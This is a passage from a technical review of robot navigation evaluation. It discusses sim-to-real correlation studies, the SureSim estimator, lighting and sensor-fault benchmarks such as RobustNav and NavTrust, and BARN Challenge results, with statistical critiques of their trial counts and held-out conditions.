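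The experiment also removed one of the hardest parts of real navigation, working out where the robot is. The LoCoBot's own sensors were off by about 40 cm, twice the distance allowed for success, so Kadian and colleagues fitted a lidar that reduced the error to about 7 cm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* reports that policies that succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation with perfect position information succeeded 0.3% of the time without it and with realistic noise in the camera and movements.

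The study soon influenced later work. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) made the ability to predict real performance a focus of its PointNav task. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, could not run real experiments during the pandemic, so they used a second simulated environment in place of reality. They turned sliding off and cited the earlier study's high coefficient as a reason to expect their conclusions to hold on a real LoCoBot. However, their second environment added camera noise and movement errors, whereas the 2020 study had found its best match without movement errors and had not varied camera noise. The coefficient therefore only partly supports their method.

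### A copy made with a phone

In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced the specialist 3D camera with an iPhone. Recording a room took 20–30 minutes, and turning the recording into a simulated room with their own method took another one or two hours. The robot had to find the place shown in a photograph and stop within a metre of it. The correlation between simulated and real success ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, depending on how they built the simulated room.

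The main real test used six policies in one lounge, with ten runs each. Two policies had trained only in large collections of simulated homes and succeeded in 50% and 10% of runs. The other four had extra training in a copy of the lounge and succeeded in 40% to 70%. If each correlation coefficient used all six policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.87 would run from about 0.2 to 0.99. As with the DeepRacer checkpoints, much of the correlation could come from one very poor policy, the one with 10% success.

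The lounge was not a held-out condition for the four policies with extra training. This can also inflate their simulated scores, because a policy can learn the flaws of the copy in which it will be tested. Chhablani and colleagues trained two more policies from scratch in copies of the lounge alone. According to the supplement to *EmbodiedSplat*, both reached 74% success in the simulated lounge early in training. On the real robot, one succeeded in five of ten runs and the other in one. That difference could be luck (*p* = 0.14), but neither result supports choosing a policy by its score in the simulator where it trained. The supplement attributes the failures to changes in lighting, sensor noise and inaccurate movements.

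Robot-arm studies also report high correlations. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared simulated success at picking up objects with results from 752 real tasks in RoboArena, a network that tests policies on real arms at different sites. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. They had fewer real runs for opening and closing drawers and doors, and those results were less certain. Their benchmark includes navigation, but they did not compare those scores with reality. They also varied the lighting in simulation and found little effect on picking. The high correlation does not confirm that finding, because it measures how well simulation ranks policies overall, not how well it predicts their response to a change in lighting.

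In *Splat2Act* (2026), one policy succeeded in 66.7% of simulated trials and 63.9% of real ones, and another succeeded in 50.0% of simulated trials and 58.3% of real ones. The policies rank in the same order in both, but with only two policies, that would happen half the time by chance. In simulation, they also differed by only two successes out of 12.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulation can also help to estimate the success rate of a single policy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method for this called SureSim. The tester runs the policy in many simulated situations, recreates a few of those situations in reality, and uses the differences to correct the simulated average. In its simplest form, the estimate is

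$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average score in *N* simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score *Y* and the simulated score *f* in *n* matched pairs. If simulated scores are always ten points too high, the second term subtracts ten points.

Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate and tested it on 60 other objects. They averaged its score for each object over five real runs, giving partial credit for a successful grasp. The real scores averaged 0.246 and the matched simulated scores 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference as a correction to the average of 0.174 for another 700 simulated objects gives a combined estimate of about 0.23.

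The gain in precision depends on how much the differences vary. With real trials alone, the standard error is the square root of the variance of *Y* divided by *n*. With a very large number of simulated trials, the variance of *Y* − *f* replaces the variance of *Y*. In this test the variances were 0.104 for *Y* and 0.054 for *Y* − *f*, so the standard error could fall from 0.042 to about 0.030. The 90% confidence interval narrowed by less, from 0.187 to 0.16, or 14.4%, partly because SureSim must allow for corrections over a wider range than the scores themselves to guarantee its coverage even for small samples. SureSim saved about 25% of the real trials, since the tester would have needed about a third more to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone.

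If the simulated and real scores vary equally, simulation helps only if the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. This correlation is measured across situations for one policy, whereas SRCC is measured across policies. A simulator could therefore rank policies correctly but be useless for SureSim because it doesn't predict which routes a given policy will do badly on.

Badithela and colleagues found such a failure with a general-purpose arm policy whose average scores were close, at 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation. But the correlation between real and simulated scores across situations was −0.05, and the differences between them varied twice as much as the real scores. Adding simulated trials did not narrow the interval.

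Prediction is difficult partly because a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting point. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by running 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaging the results, which gives a steadier prediction without extra real runs.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired and simulated situations come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues paired about 120 real objects with simulated versions and took additional simulated objects from another collection. In a second test of the general-purpose policy, the additional objects were harder in simulation, where the policy averaged 0.772 on them and 0.820 on the paired ones. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the additional objects really are harder, 0.78 is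 an estimate for a mixture of objects that nobody tested in reality.

For a navigation robot, the paired runs would have to include the conditions of interest. Pairs from a shaded track can correct the simulator's errors in shade but not in sunlight. With only six pairs in sunlight, the correction would be estimated from six differences, however many laps the simulator ran.

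## RobustNav, VLN-PE and NavTrust: lighting and sensor tests in simulation

In a simulator, testers can darken a room, blur the camera or make the wheels slip, and repeat the same thousand routes under each change. *RobustNav*, an early benchmark from 2021, did this, unlike the Habitat study. Researchers still use its tests.

### Camera and motion faults in RobustNav

In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues trained policies in 60 simulated apartments and tested them on about 1,100 routes in 15 others. They used two tasks. In PointNav, which the Habitat study also used, the policy is given the location of its goal. In ObjectNav, it must find a type of object, such as a television, without being told where to look.

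The policies trained with clear images and small movement errors. For the tests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues added simulated faults, which this literature calls corruptions. Seven affect the colour image: low light, motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise, spatter on the lens, a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees. The other four affect movement:

- A fixed error in the length of each step and the size of each turn stands in for a different floor.
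- A random error at every step stands in for a floor with slippery and rough patches.
- A drift sends the robot up to 10 degrees to one side when it drives forward.
- A motor failure disables either left or right turns for the whole run.

These are some of the success rates, with the adjustable image faults at their most severe level:

| Fault | PointNav, colour | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
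|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Narrow view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Fixed movement error | 92.8% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| Motor failure | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

Low light lowered the colour-only PointNav policy's success rate by 4 percentage points, but the ObjectNav policy lost about two-thirds of its successes. This is probably because a PointNav policy needs the image mainly to avoid obstacles, whereas an ObjectNav policy also has to recognise its target. A lighting result for one task is therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same apartments.

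Depth images protected the PointNav policy from almost every image fault, but did not help when a motor failed. The robot could still reach the goal by making 11 right turns of 30 degrees in place of one left turn, within a limit of 300 steps. The policies had never needed to do this in training, and they reached the goal only about a fifth of the time.

Success rates also don't show how often a robot collides. With defocus blur, the colour-only PointNav policy still reached its goal in three-quarters of the runs, but collisions made an average of 14.6 moves fail per run, up from 2.6. On a real robot, that many collisions could end the test.

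Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the same seven image faults to an image-recognition network of the type used in their policies. Speckle noise reduced its accuracy from 70% to 8%, and spatter reduced it to 20%. In PointNav, however, spatter did far more harm than speckle noise. The ranking of all seven faults by harm to recognition is almost unrelated to their ranking by harm to colour-only PointNav (rank correlation 0.04), so testers cannot rely on image-recognition results to decide which faults matter for navigation.

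With 1,100 routes, the margin of error for each success rate is at most about 3 percentage points. The margin would be wider for estimating success in new apartments, because routes in the same apartment share walls and furniture.

Rajic's *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* tested two successful entries from the 2021 Habitat Challenge under similar faults. Both did worse overall, but the one whose designers had worked on robustness handled several of the faults easily.

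### Changing the light instead of the image

RobustNav imitates low light by altering the camera image. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLN-PE, a simulator that changes the lights in the scene and recalculates how each surface looks. In its lighting test, a simulated humanoid robot follows written directions through scans of real buildings. The main light is set to 5000 for day and 300 for night. In a third condition, the light comes from the robot, which can cause reflections on the wall ahead and leave the sides darker.

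The success rates over 1,347 routes in unseen buildings were:

| Policy | Input | Light at 5000 | Light at 300 | Light from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Colour | 22.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| CMA | Colour and depth | 18.8% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| RDP | Colour and depth | 22.0% | 22.3% | 22.8% |

NaVid lost more than half its successes in the dark. The changes for CMA and RDP are small enough to be due to chance. In buildings that CMA and RDP had seen in training, NaVid fell by 7 points at the night setting, CMA by 2 and RDP by 3.

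Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, which is plausible because the simulator calculates depth from the shape of the room, whatever the light. But the policies also differ in their training. CMA and RDP were trained on images from VLN-PE, while NaVid was trained only on other data. RobustNav tests the effect of depth more directly by comparing versions of the same policy with and without it, and there too depth helped in low light.

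Re-lighting a scan only approximates a real change in lighting. The surfaces come from photographs, so shadows and highlights from the original room probably remain when the tester dims the lamps. The settings of 5000 and 300 are also not in lux, and a real camera may compensate for dim light, as happened with Cowling's robot arm.

An image filter changes the picture without modelling where the lamps are, so it cannot produce a shadow that stays in place on the floor as the robot approaches. But it can easily add the grain that a real sensor produces in the dark. NavTrust's low-light filter, for example, darkens the image unevenly and, in one version, adds four kinds of sensor noise. A tester who wants to imitate a dark room should combine re-lighting with sensor noise.

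Depth is not the only protection against poor light. Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, trained a policy that uses only colour images and a written instruction. It drives to an object that is already in view, which is an easier task than following directions through a building. They trained it in one simulated room and tested it in another at five light levels, with three alternative pretrained vision models. Each success rate comes from about 360 runs:

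| Vision model | Very low light | Low | Default | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.8% | 63.9% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| SigLIP | 64.6% | 71.3% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 75.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 81.4% |

Each model's success fell by 9 to 13 points from default to very low light, more than chance would normally produce. None of the other changes from the default was clearly beyond chance. Training included images with altered colours, contrast and sharpness, which probably helped.

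The second room was not fully held out, because Subedi and colleagues used results from it to choose between three versions of the policy. Each version connected the vision model to the rest of the policy at a different layer. The one they kept succeeded 80.5% of the time in that room, and the others succeeded 47% and 46% of the time. Luck is unlikely to have decided the choice, given such a large gap.

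### When the depth readings are wrong

In the RobustNav and VLN-PE results above, the policies receive accurate depth readings even when the colour image is poor. Lighting can also make a real depth sensor fail. Direct sun can overwhelm a sensor that projects infrared light, though it works in a dark room. A sensor that compares two ordinary images needs light just as a colour camera does.

Jiang and colleagues tested faults in both kinds of image in NavTrust. Of their seven policies, three follow written directions and four search for an object. The eight image faults are motion blur, defocus blur, spatter, lens flare, low light with and without sensor noise, an object blocking the centre of the view, and frames that randomly go black. The four depth faults are:

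- random noise in the distance readings
- missing readings, as from glass or shiny surfaces
- false distances caused by light that bounces off several surfaces
- coarse rounding of the distances.

Policies with depth again did better in the image tests. When frames randomly went black, success rates fell by 22, 25 and 27 points for three colour-only policies, and by 15 and 0 points for two policies with depth. VLFM, which combines a pretrained vision-language model with a map built from depth readings, held up best across the image faults. It kept an average of 94% of its normal success rate, and low light changed that rate by a couple of points at most.

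Random depth noise reduced the success rate of VLFM, the policy most robust to bad colour images, from 50% to 0%. L3MVN, which also searches for objects, fell from 50% to 2%. The noise had much less effect on WMNav, which fell from 55% to 49%, and on ETPNav, which fell from 56% to 53%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the results by how each policy uses depth. False readings can fill a map with obstacles that do not exist, leaving the robot no clear path. WMNav makes its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to work out positions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ETPNav uses depth alone to choose the points it drives towards, yet it lost only 3 points. Perhaps its trained depth network averages out random errors. Missing readings reduced its success much more, to 37%.

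### What a retention score can hide

NavTrust summarises robustness with a performance retention score, the average share of normal performance that a policy keeps:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}$$

Here *m*₀ is the policy's success rate without faults, *m*ₖ is its success rate under fault *k*, and *K* is the number of faults. Jiang and colleagues also calculate the score using SPL instead of success rate.

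L3MVN normally succeeds 50% of the time. Under the four depth faults, it succeeds 2%, 25%, 34% and 51% of the time. The average is 28%, which is 0.56 of its normal rate, so its score is 0.56. A policy that dropped from 50% to 28% under every fault would get the same score, but L3MVN works normally with coarse rounding and almost never works with random noise. Someone choosing a policy for a robot with a noisy depth sensor would need the separate figures.

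Dividing by normal performance can also make a weaker policy look better. In very low light, the LCLA policy with CLIP kept 86% of its normal success rate and the one with SigLIP kept 84%. But the SigLIP policy succeeded in 65% of runs at that light level, and the CLIP policy in 54%.

In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used RobustNav's seven image faults to test a policy built from spiking neurons, units that communicate in brief pulses. In ObjectNav, the spiking policy kept 40% of its normal success rate under the faults, compared with 27% for a conventional policy. It still failed about six times in seven, with an average success rate of 13.7%, compared with 8.5% for the conventional policy.

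Zhang and colleagues say they reimplemented the conventional policy and trained it in the same way as the new one. However, its ObjectNav results match those of the 2021 RobustNav policy to two decimal places. If these are the 2021 results, differences in training may explain part of the new policy's improvement.

The severity of a fault matters as well as its type. RobustNav's main results use the highest of five severity levels for the adjustable image faults, and its supplement adds results at level 3 (Chattopadhyay, 2021). NavTrust normally uses a severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test at one level can show that a policy fails at that level, but not the severity at which failures begin.

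The LCLA results show that a test at one light level can miss where performance starts to drop. If Subedi and colleagues had tested only low light, they would have found no clear effect. Testing only very low light would have shown a clear drop, but not whether it began with slight dimming. Because they tested five levels, an operator who needs 70% success can see that SigLIP2 stays above that rate throughout, while SigLIP falls below it only in very low light.

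Severity numbers are also hard to compare between faults. Half-strength flare and half-strength blur share no physical unit, so changing the scale of either one can make it look more harmful. To apply the results to a particular building, a tester would have to match the scale to something measurable, such as the brightness of images from the robot's own camera.

### Training on the faults used in the test

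Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked researchers who use RobustNav not to train on its test faults, and their results show how much such training can raise success rates. Their PointNav policy trained without random crops, shifts and colour changes had a 34% success rate with spatter. Extra training with rewards under the spatter fault raised this to 92%. A policy trained with the random image changes, but not on spatter, had a 24% success rate.

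The 92% shows how well the policy can adapt to spatter, not how it would handle a new fault. The random changes raised success with the narrow view from 42% to 72%, but that test is not entirely new either, because cropping, one of those changes, also removes part of the view.

In NavTrust, Jiang and colleagues retrained ETPNav on the kinds of fault they used in the test. They tried six methods, with these retention scores:

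| Training method | Image faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| A new fault in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One fault throughout each run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| One fault per run, with the hardest faults more often | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One fault per run, at higher severity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Imitating a policy already trained on faults | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adding small trainable layers | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Before retraining, the score for depth faults was 0.62. These results are useful to an operator who expects exactly these faults, but the faults are no longer held out. The third method further weakens the separation between training and testing, because an earlier evaluation determined which faults the policy trained on most.

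Jiang and colleagues could test robustness to new faults more fairly by training on seven image faults, testing on the eighth and repeating this for each fault. They should probably hold out similar faults together, because training a policy on low light with noise also prepares it for low light without noise.

The small differences between methods are unreliable. Training at higher severity raised the depth score from 0.72 to 0.75, but success fell from 59% to 42% with random noise and rose from 43% to 62% with bounced light. Such large changes in opposite directions could be due to chance in training, so the slightly higher average is weak evidence that training with more severe faults works better.

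All the scores in the table are consistent with using the original policy's 65% success rate without faults as the baseline. Using the same baseline for every method prevents a method from improving its score by making the policy worse without faults. But the scores don't show whether retraining made the policy worse in this way, so an operator would also need each retrained policy's success rate without faults.

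### NavTrust's check on a real robot

Jiang and colleagues also ran two of the policies on a real mobile robot in a laboratory. Uni-NaVid uses only colour images, and ETPNav also uses depth. They counted the moves each policy needed to reach the goal:

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | ETPNav retrained on faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 25 | 25 | not given |
| Low light with noise | failed | 50 | 42 |
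| Black frames | failed | 52 | 46 |

They also altered the written directions. ETPNav failed both when some words were missing and when the wording was more formal. Uni-NaVid reached the goal in 41 moves with words missing and in 55 with the formal wording. After a language model simplified the formal directions, ETPNav reached the goal in 49 moves and Uni-NaVid in 33.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gains from retraining transfer to the real world. They report one move count or one failure for each condition and do not state the number of runs. If each result comes from a single run, a failure is consistent with any true success rate from 0% to 97.5%, and a success with any from 2.5% to 100%. Pooling the two image faults would give ETPNav two successes in two runs and Uni-NaVid none. If the policies were equally good, a difference this large would still occur by chance a third of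 the time (*p* = 0.33).

Comparing move counts also requires repeated runs. If the number of moves to the goal has a standard deviation of 8 between runs, a tester would need about 16 successful runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 50 moves to 42. The real-world results agree with the simulated ones but are too few to confirm them. The black-frame fault alters the image rather than the light in the laboratory, so it does not test how the camera responds to a dark room.

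Subedi and colleagues ran many more real trials, 82 for each of three policies on a small wheeled robot. The LCLA policy succeeded 70.7% of the time. A policy trained to copy actions directly succeeded 40.2% of the time, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. LeLaN, an earlier policy trained on many navigation videos, succeeded 60.9% of the time, and its difference from LCLA could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). The trials varied the objects, starting positions and backgrounds, but did not repeat the simulator's five light levels.

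## The BARN Challenge: unseen obstacle courses in simulation and on a real robot

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge changes the robot's route to the goal, while a change of lighting or a blurred lens leaves it the same. Teams have competed in the challenge every year since 2022 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. Each team writes software that must drive a standard robot through dense obstacles without touching any, first in simulation and then, for the finalists, on three real courses. These obstacles stand in the robot's way, unlike the screens around the DeepRacer track.

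Some teams enter learned policies, while others enter classical planners, algorithms that engineers write by hand and adjust through parameters such as how much room to leave around an obstacle.

### The robot, the courses and the score

The robot is a Jackal, a four-wheeled machine with a top speed of 2 m/s. Its lidar scans a flat 270-degree arc that leaves out the area behind the robot. Xiao, Xu and colleagues describe the first contest in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) and have reported on each later one under the same title. The simulated courses measure 5 by 5 metres, and a program places the obstacles at random. Teams can practise on 300 public courses and generate more, but the organisers score them on ten runs on each of 50 secret courses.

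The score for a run is

$$s = S \times \frac{T_0}{\text{clip}(T,\,2T_0,\,8T_0)}$$

Here *S* is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise, and *T* is the time it took. *T*₀ is the time it would need to drive the shortest path at 2 m/s. As in PPO, "clip" keeps the value within the two limits. In 2022 and 2023 the lower limit was 4*T*₀, which capped the score at 0.25. In 2024 the organisers reduced the limit to 2*T*₀, which raised the cap to 0.5, because several teams had come close to the old cap.

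For a course with a 10 m path, *T*₀ is 5 seconds, and a successful run earns:

| Time | Average speed | Score in 2022–2023 | Score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 m/s | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The old rule gave no reward for averaging more than 0.5 m/s. Under the new one, a robot that averages 1 m/s but crashes in half its runs scores 0.25, the same as a robot that averages 0.5 m/s and never crashes, though few operators would consider the two equally good.

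The choice of limit can also change which entry ranks higher. In 2022, Temple University's entry scored 0.2415 and the University of Texas at Austin's scored 0.2310. The all-time leaderboard on the BARN Challenge's web page, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026), lists new scores for both entries under the current limit, with Austin's at 0.4594 and Temple's at 0.4039.

When a robot is fast enough to reach the cap on nearly every course, its score is half its success rate. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports a learned policy that succeeded on 86.33% of the 300 public courses and scored 0.4313. An earlier learned policy succeeded on 84.00%, a gap of seven courses that could easily be due to chance.

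Researchers also use the BARN courses outside the contest, but they choose different ones. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) uses 100 difficult public courses, while *APPLV* (2026) trains on 300 courses and tests on 300 new ones. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable with each other or with the contest's leaderboard.

### Tuning on the test course

For the 2022 finals, the organisers built three courses from about 200 cardboard boxes. Each course had one obvious passage, with only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. A robot with 3 cm to spare on each side will touch a box if it drives one metre two degrees off course.

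The organisers had planned to run the three finalists' software as submitted, but no team could finish a single trial without a collision. The organisers therefore gave each team 30 minutes to adjust its software before each course, then a 30-minute session to run up to five timed trials, and counted the best three.

After this change, the courses were no longer held out, so the results measure how well a team can fit its software to a particular course in a limited time. This measure is useful to a warehouse owner who can pay an engineer to set up each robot, but much less useful to a company whose customers will unpack the robot at home.

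Tuning matters so much partly because planners add a safety margin around obstacles. If a gap leaves 3 cm on each side of the robot and the margin is 5 cm, the planner will treat the gap as blocked. If the margin is too small, a slight steering error causes a collision. The 2023 winners, from KU Leuven and Flanders Make, gradually reduced this margin in their route planner until it found a path.

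A learned policy has no such margin to adjust. Temple had trained its policy by reinforcement learning on a smaller robot, in a simulated lobby full of pedestrians, and could not retrain it during the contest. Most of its collisions were grazes along the side, which the smaller robot might have avoided. The team spent its tuning time on a hand-written backup rule that turned the robot away from nearby obstacles, but found no settings that worked for a whole course. Austin's classical planner had many parameters, which the team tuned for the first 20 minutes of each session. The team then completed three cautious trials and tried to go faster, usually crashing.

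Counting the best three of five trials also raises the scores. Over three courses, a robot that succeeds half the time would average 6.8 successes out of nine and have a one in eight chance of a perfect nine. The 2023 winners scored nine out of nine but completed 12 of their 15 timed trials (80%).

### Simulated and real rankings

These are the results for every team that reached the real courses, in order of simulated score within each year:

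| Year | Team | Simulated score | Counted real successes out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple | 0.2415 | 2 |
| 2022 | UT Austin | 0.2310 | 8 |
| 2022 | Virginia | 0.2200 | 4 |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make | 0.2490 | 9 |
| 2023 | Inventec | 0.2445 | 6 |
| 2023 | Almeria | 0.2439 | 5 |
| 2023 | UT Austin | 0.2424 | 3 |
| 2023 | Temple | 0.2290 | 0 |
| 2023 | Virginia | 0.2237 | 4 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI | 0.4762 | 6 |
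| 2024 | AIMS | 0.4723 | 5 |
| 2024 | EIT-NUS | 0.3795 | 0 |
| 2024 | MLDA_EEE | 0.2476 | 5 |
| 2025 | RobotiXX | 0.4873 | 3 |
| 2025 | EW-Glab | 0.4736 | 1 |
| 2025 | RRSL | 0.3558 | 7 |
| 2025 | Virginia | 0.3475 | 1 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 |
| 2026 | EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 |
| 2026 | UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 |
| 2026 | Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 |

In 2022 the team that won in simulation came last on the real courses. The simulated and real rankings agreed much better in 2023, when they ordered only two of the 15 pairs of teams differently. Over all five years, leaving out two ties, the simulated rankings matched the real order for 26 of 34 pairs, compared with about 17 expected from guessing.

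This is weaker evidence for the simulator than the Habitat study provides. Kadian and colleagues ran the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, but BARN teams change their software between the two. A skilled team will probably write good software for the simulator and also tune it well at the venue, so the two rankings could agree even if software's score in simulation predicted little about how the same software would perform on the robot.

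Small differences in simulated score near the cap are also a poor guide to real performance. In 2023 the top four teams scored between 0.2424 and 0.2490 in simulation, but their successful runs on the real robot ranged from three to nine. A low score is ambiguous. RRSL, a team from Michigan Technological University, came seventh in simulation in 2025 with a score of 0.3558 and won the finals. Its simulated robot could have succeeded in every run but driven slowly, or driven fast and failed in 29% of runs.

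According to Xiao and colleagues (2023), Temple's simulated score fell from 0.2415 to 0.2290 in 2023 because the team had concentrated on the gap between simulation and reality. The team could not travel to London, so the organisers ran its submitted software without tuning, and it failed every trial. The other five teams had 20 minutes to tune before each course, so the result does not show whether Temple's work on the gap helped or whether its policy was worse than theirs. A fair comparison would have required running all six entries untuned.

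Learned policies have done well in some years. Inventec came second in 2023 with a learned policy and hand-written rules for checking each move and recovering from trouble. In 2024 LiCS-KI, a team from the Korean university KAIST, won both the simulated and the real contest. Its policy learned by imitating the previous year's winning planner in simulation, with random errors added to the planner's commands so that the training data also included recoveries (Xiao et al., 2024). On the real robot, the team added a safety check that could override the policy. The robot completed all ten timed trials on the first two courses and none of the five on the third, tightest course.

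Ranking teams by average time can also penalise a team for completing a longer course. In 2024, AIMS and MLDA_EEE tied on five successes, and MLDA_EEE took second place because its average time was shorter. But AIMS had completed the long third course, which raised its average, while MLDA_EEE had not. Since 2026, the organisers have divided each robot's time by that of a person driving the same course by remote control.

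### Running without tuning in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the organisers tried again to ban tuning. On the first course, each team had five minutes to set up its software without access to the course, then ran five trials in a row. Xiao and colleagues report that RRSL completed all five, although its robot brushed against boxes in two of them. The new rules allowed this as long as the box did not move. The other three teams failed all 15 of their trials.

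The organisers and teams then agreed to allow tuning on the remaining courses. Each team first made one untuned run, called a "cold trial", which could earn a bonus success. Cold trials continued in 2026, on longer and tighter courses. Over the two years, two of the 20 cold trials succeeded.

Every 2026 finalist must have succeeded in at least 90% of its simulated runs to get its score, since no run can earn more than 0.5. On the real courses, the same four teams completed one cold trial in 12. The move from simulator to robot explains only part of this drop, because every real course was tight, while the simulated set includes open courses where the robot barely has to turn. It would be fairer to compare the real results with simulated scores from only the tightest courses.

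In the cold trial on the first course, the layout, floor and physical robot are all new to the software. By the cold trials on the second and third courses, teams have already tuned their software for that robot and floor, so mainly the layout is new.

Chance events outside the software also affected the 2026 result. Xiao and colleagues describe heavy wireless interference, which was worst when a nearby car race drew a crowd. EW-Glab could not connect to its robot for most of its session on the third course and had no successful trials there. IN2BOT had no interruptions, completed three trials on that course and won by seven to five.

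No finalist in 2025 or 2026 used machine learning. The organisers say one reason classical planners still suit these courses is that they are easy to tune. The contest may therefore favour classical planners partly because it allows tuning, although nearly all of these planners failed their cold trials too.

### Training on one kind of map and testing on another

The BARN program generates only one family of layouts. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, compared four kinds of simulated map: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular corridors that meet at various angles, and tile-based layouts that mix open areas with narrow passages. They trained lidar-guided policies by reinforcement learning on each kind, and another set on all four. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, each tested on 1,000 new maps of every kind:

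| Trained on | Scattered | Maze | Corridors | Tile-based | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Corridors | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile-based | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Policies transferred much better from mazes to scattered obstacles than the other way around. Policies trained among scattered obstacles drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of maze runs. Policies trained in mazes succeeded on 84.6% of the scattered maps, but sometimes overshot the goal in open space and circled it until time ran out.

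Although mazes were the hardest maps, policies trained on them did worse on tile-based maps than policies trained among scattered obstacles. Of the policies trained on a single kind of map, the best were those trained on tile-based layouts, which are also the most varied.

The policies trained on all four kinds of map scored within half a point of the specialists or beat them, even though they had the same total amount of training. But none of the four kinds was new to them, so a test on unfamiliar maps would have to leave one kind out of training.

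### Learning when to slow down

Jestel and colleagues also gave some policies directions along a route that a planner had computed from a complete map. The average success rate was 98.9% with these directions and 90.2% for similar policies without them, and most of the gain came in mazes. BARN teams cannot rely on having such a route because the rules forbid mapping the course in advance.

The comparison controller followed the same kind of route at a fixed speed. It succeeded in 96.8% of runs at 1 m/s, 61.7% at 1.5 m/s and 24.9% at 2 m/s. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 m/s but had learned to slow down before tight passages. They reached the goal in 7.7 seconds, compared with 15.4 seconds for the controller.

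Jestel and colleagues call this the decisive advantage of learning. But the controller could not slow down, so the experiment shows that adjusting speed matters a great deal, not that a robot has to learn to do it. IN2BOT's classical planner slows before sharp turns and narrow gaps. On the BARN courses, *FlashNav* (2026) gives its learned policies a hand-written rule that lowers their top speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s when an obstacle is within 2.2 metres. A comparison with a planner that can slow down would be a fairer test of what learning adds.

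A few runs on a real robot showed failures similar to those in simulation. In a maze-like room, a policy trained among scattered obstacles hit a wall. Another, trained on all four kinds of map, entered the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. A version with memory left the dead end and found its way.

### What obstacle courses test that lighting does not

A lighting test measures whether a policy can ignore an irrelevant change, because a robot that should turn left at a bend in good light should still turn left there in dim light. A new layout changes the correct command, so the robot has to find a different route, judge whether it fits through a gap and get out of dead ends. A policy that is unaffected by lighting could still fail at all of these.

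A lidar measures distance with its own light, so lamps and shadows hardly affect it. The BARN courses suit it well, because cardboard boxes are opaque and tall enough to cross the flat plane it scans. The contest therefore cannot show whether a camera-based policy would mistake a shadow for a box, lose sight of a box in glare or misjudge a gap because the boxes match the floor. It also does not test glass, or a table whose top is above the scan.

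The failures still matter for camera-based robots. BARN robots hit boxes even though they had direct distance measurements, so better vision alone would not have prevented those collisions. The BARN Challenge lists wheel grip on the venue's floor, the motors and sensor noise as possible differences between the simulated and real robot, and a robot with a camera would face all three.

A tester could separate the two kinds of problem by running a camera-based and a lidar-based policy through the same layout of boxes in bright and dim light. If only the camera-based policy gets worse in dim light, its vision is the likely cause. If both hit the same box in either light, the tester should look first at the layout, the speed and the steering.

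## Pretrained navigation models on real robots: few trials per environment

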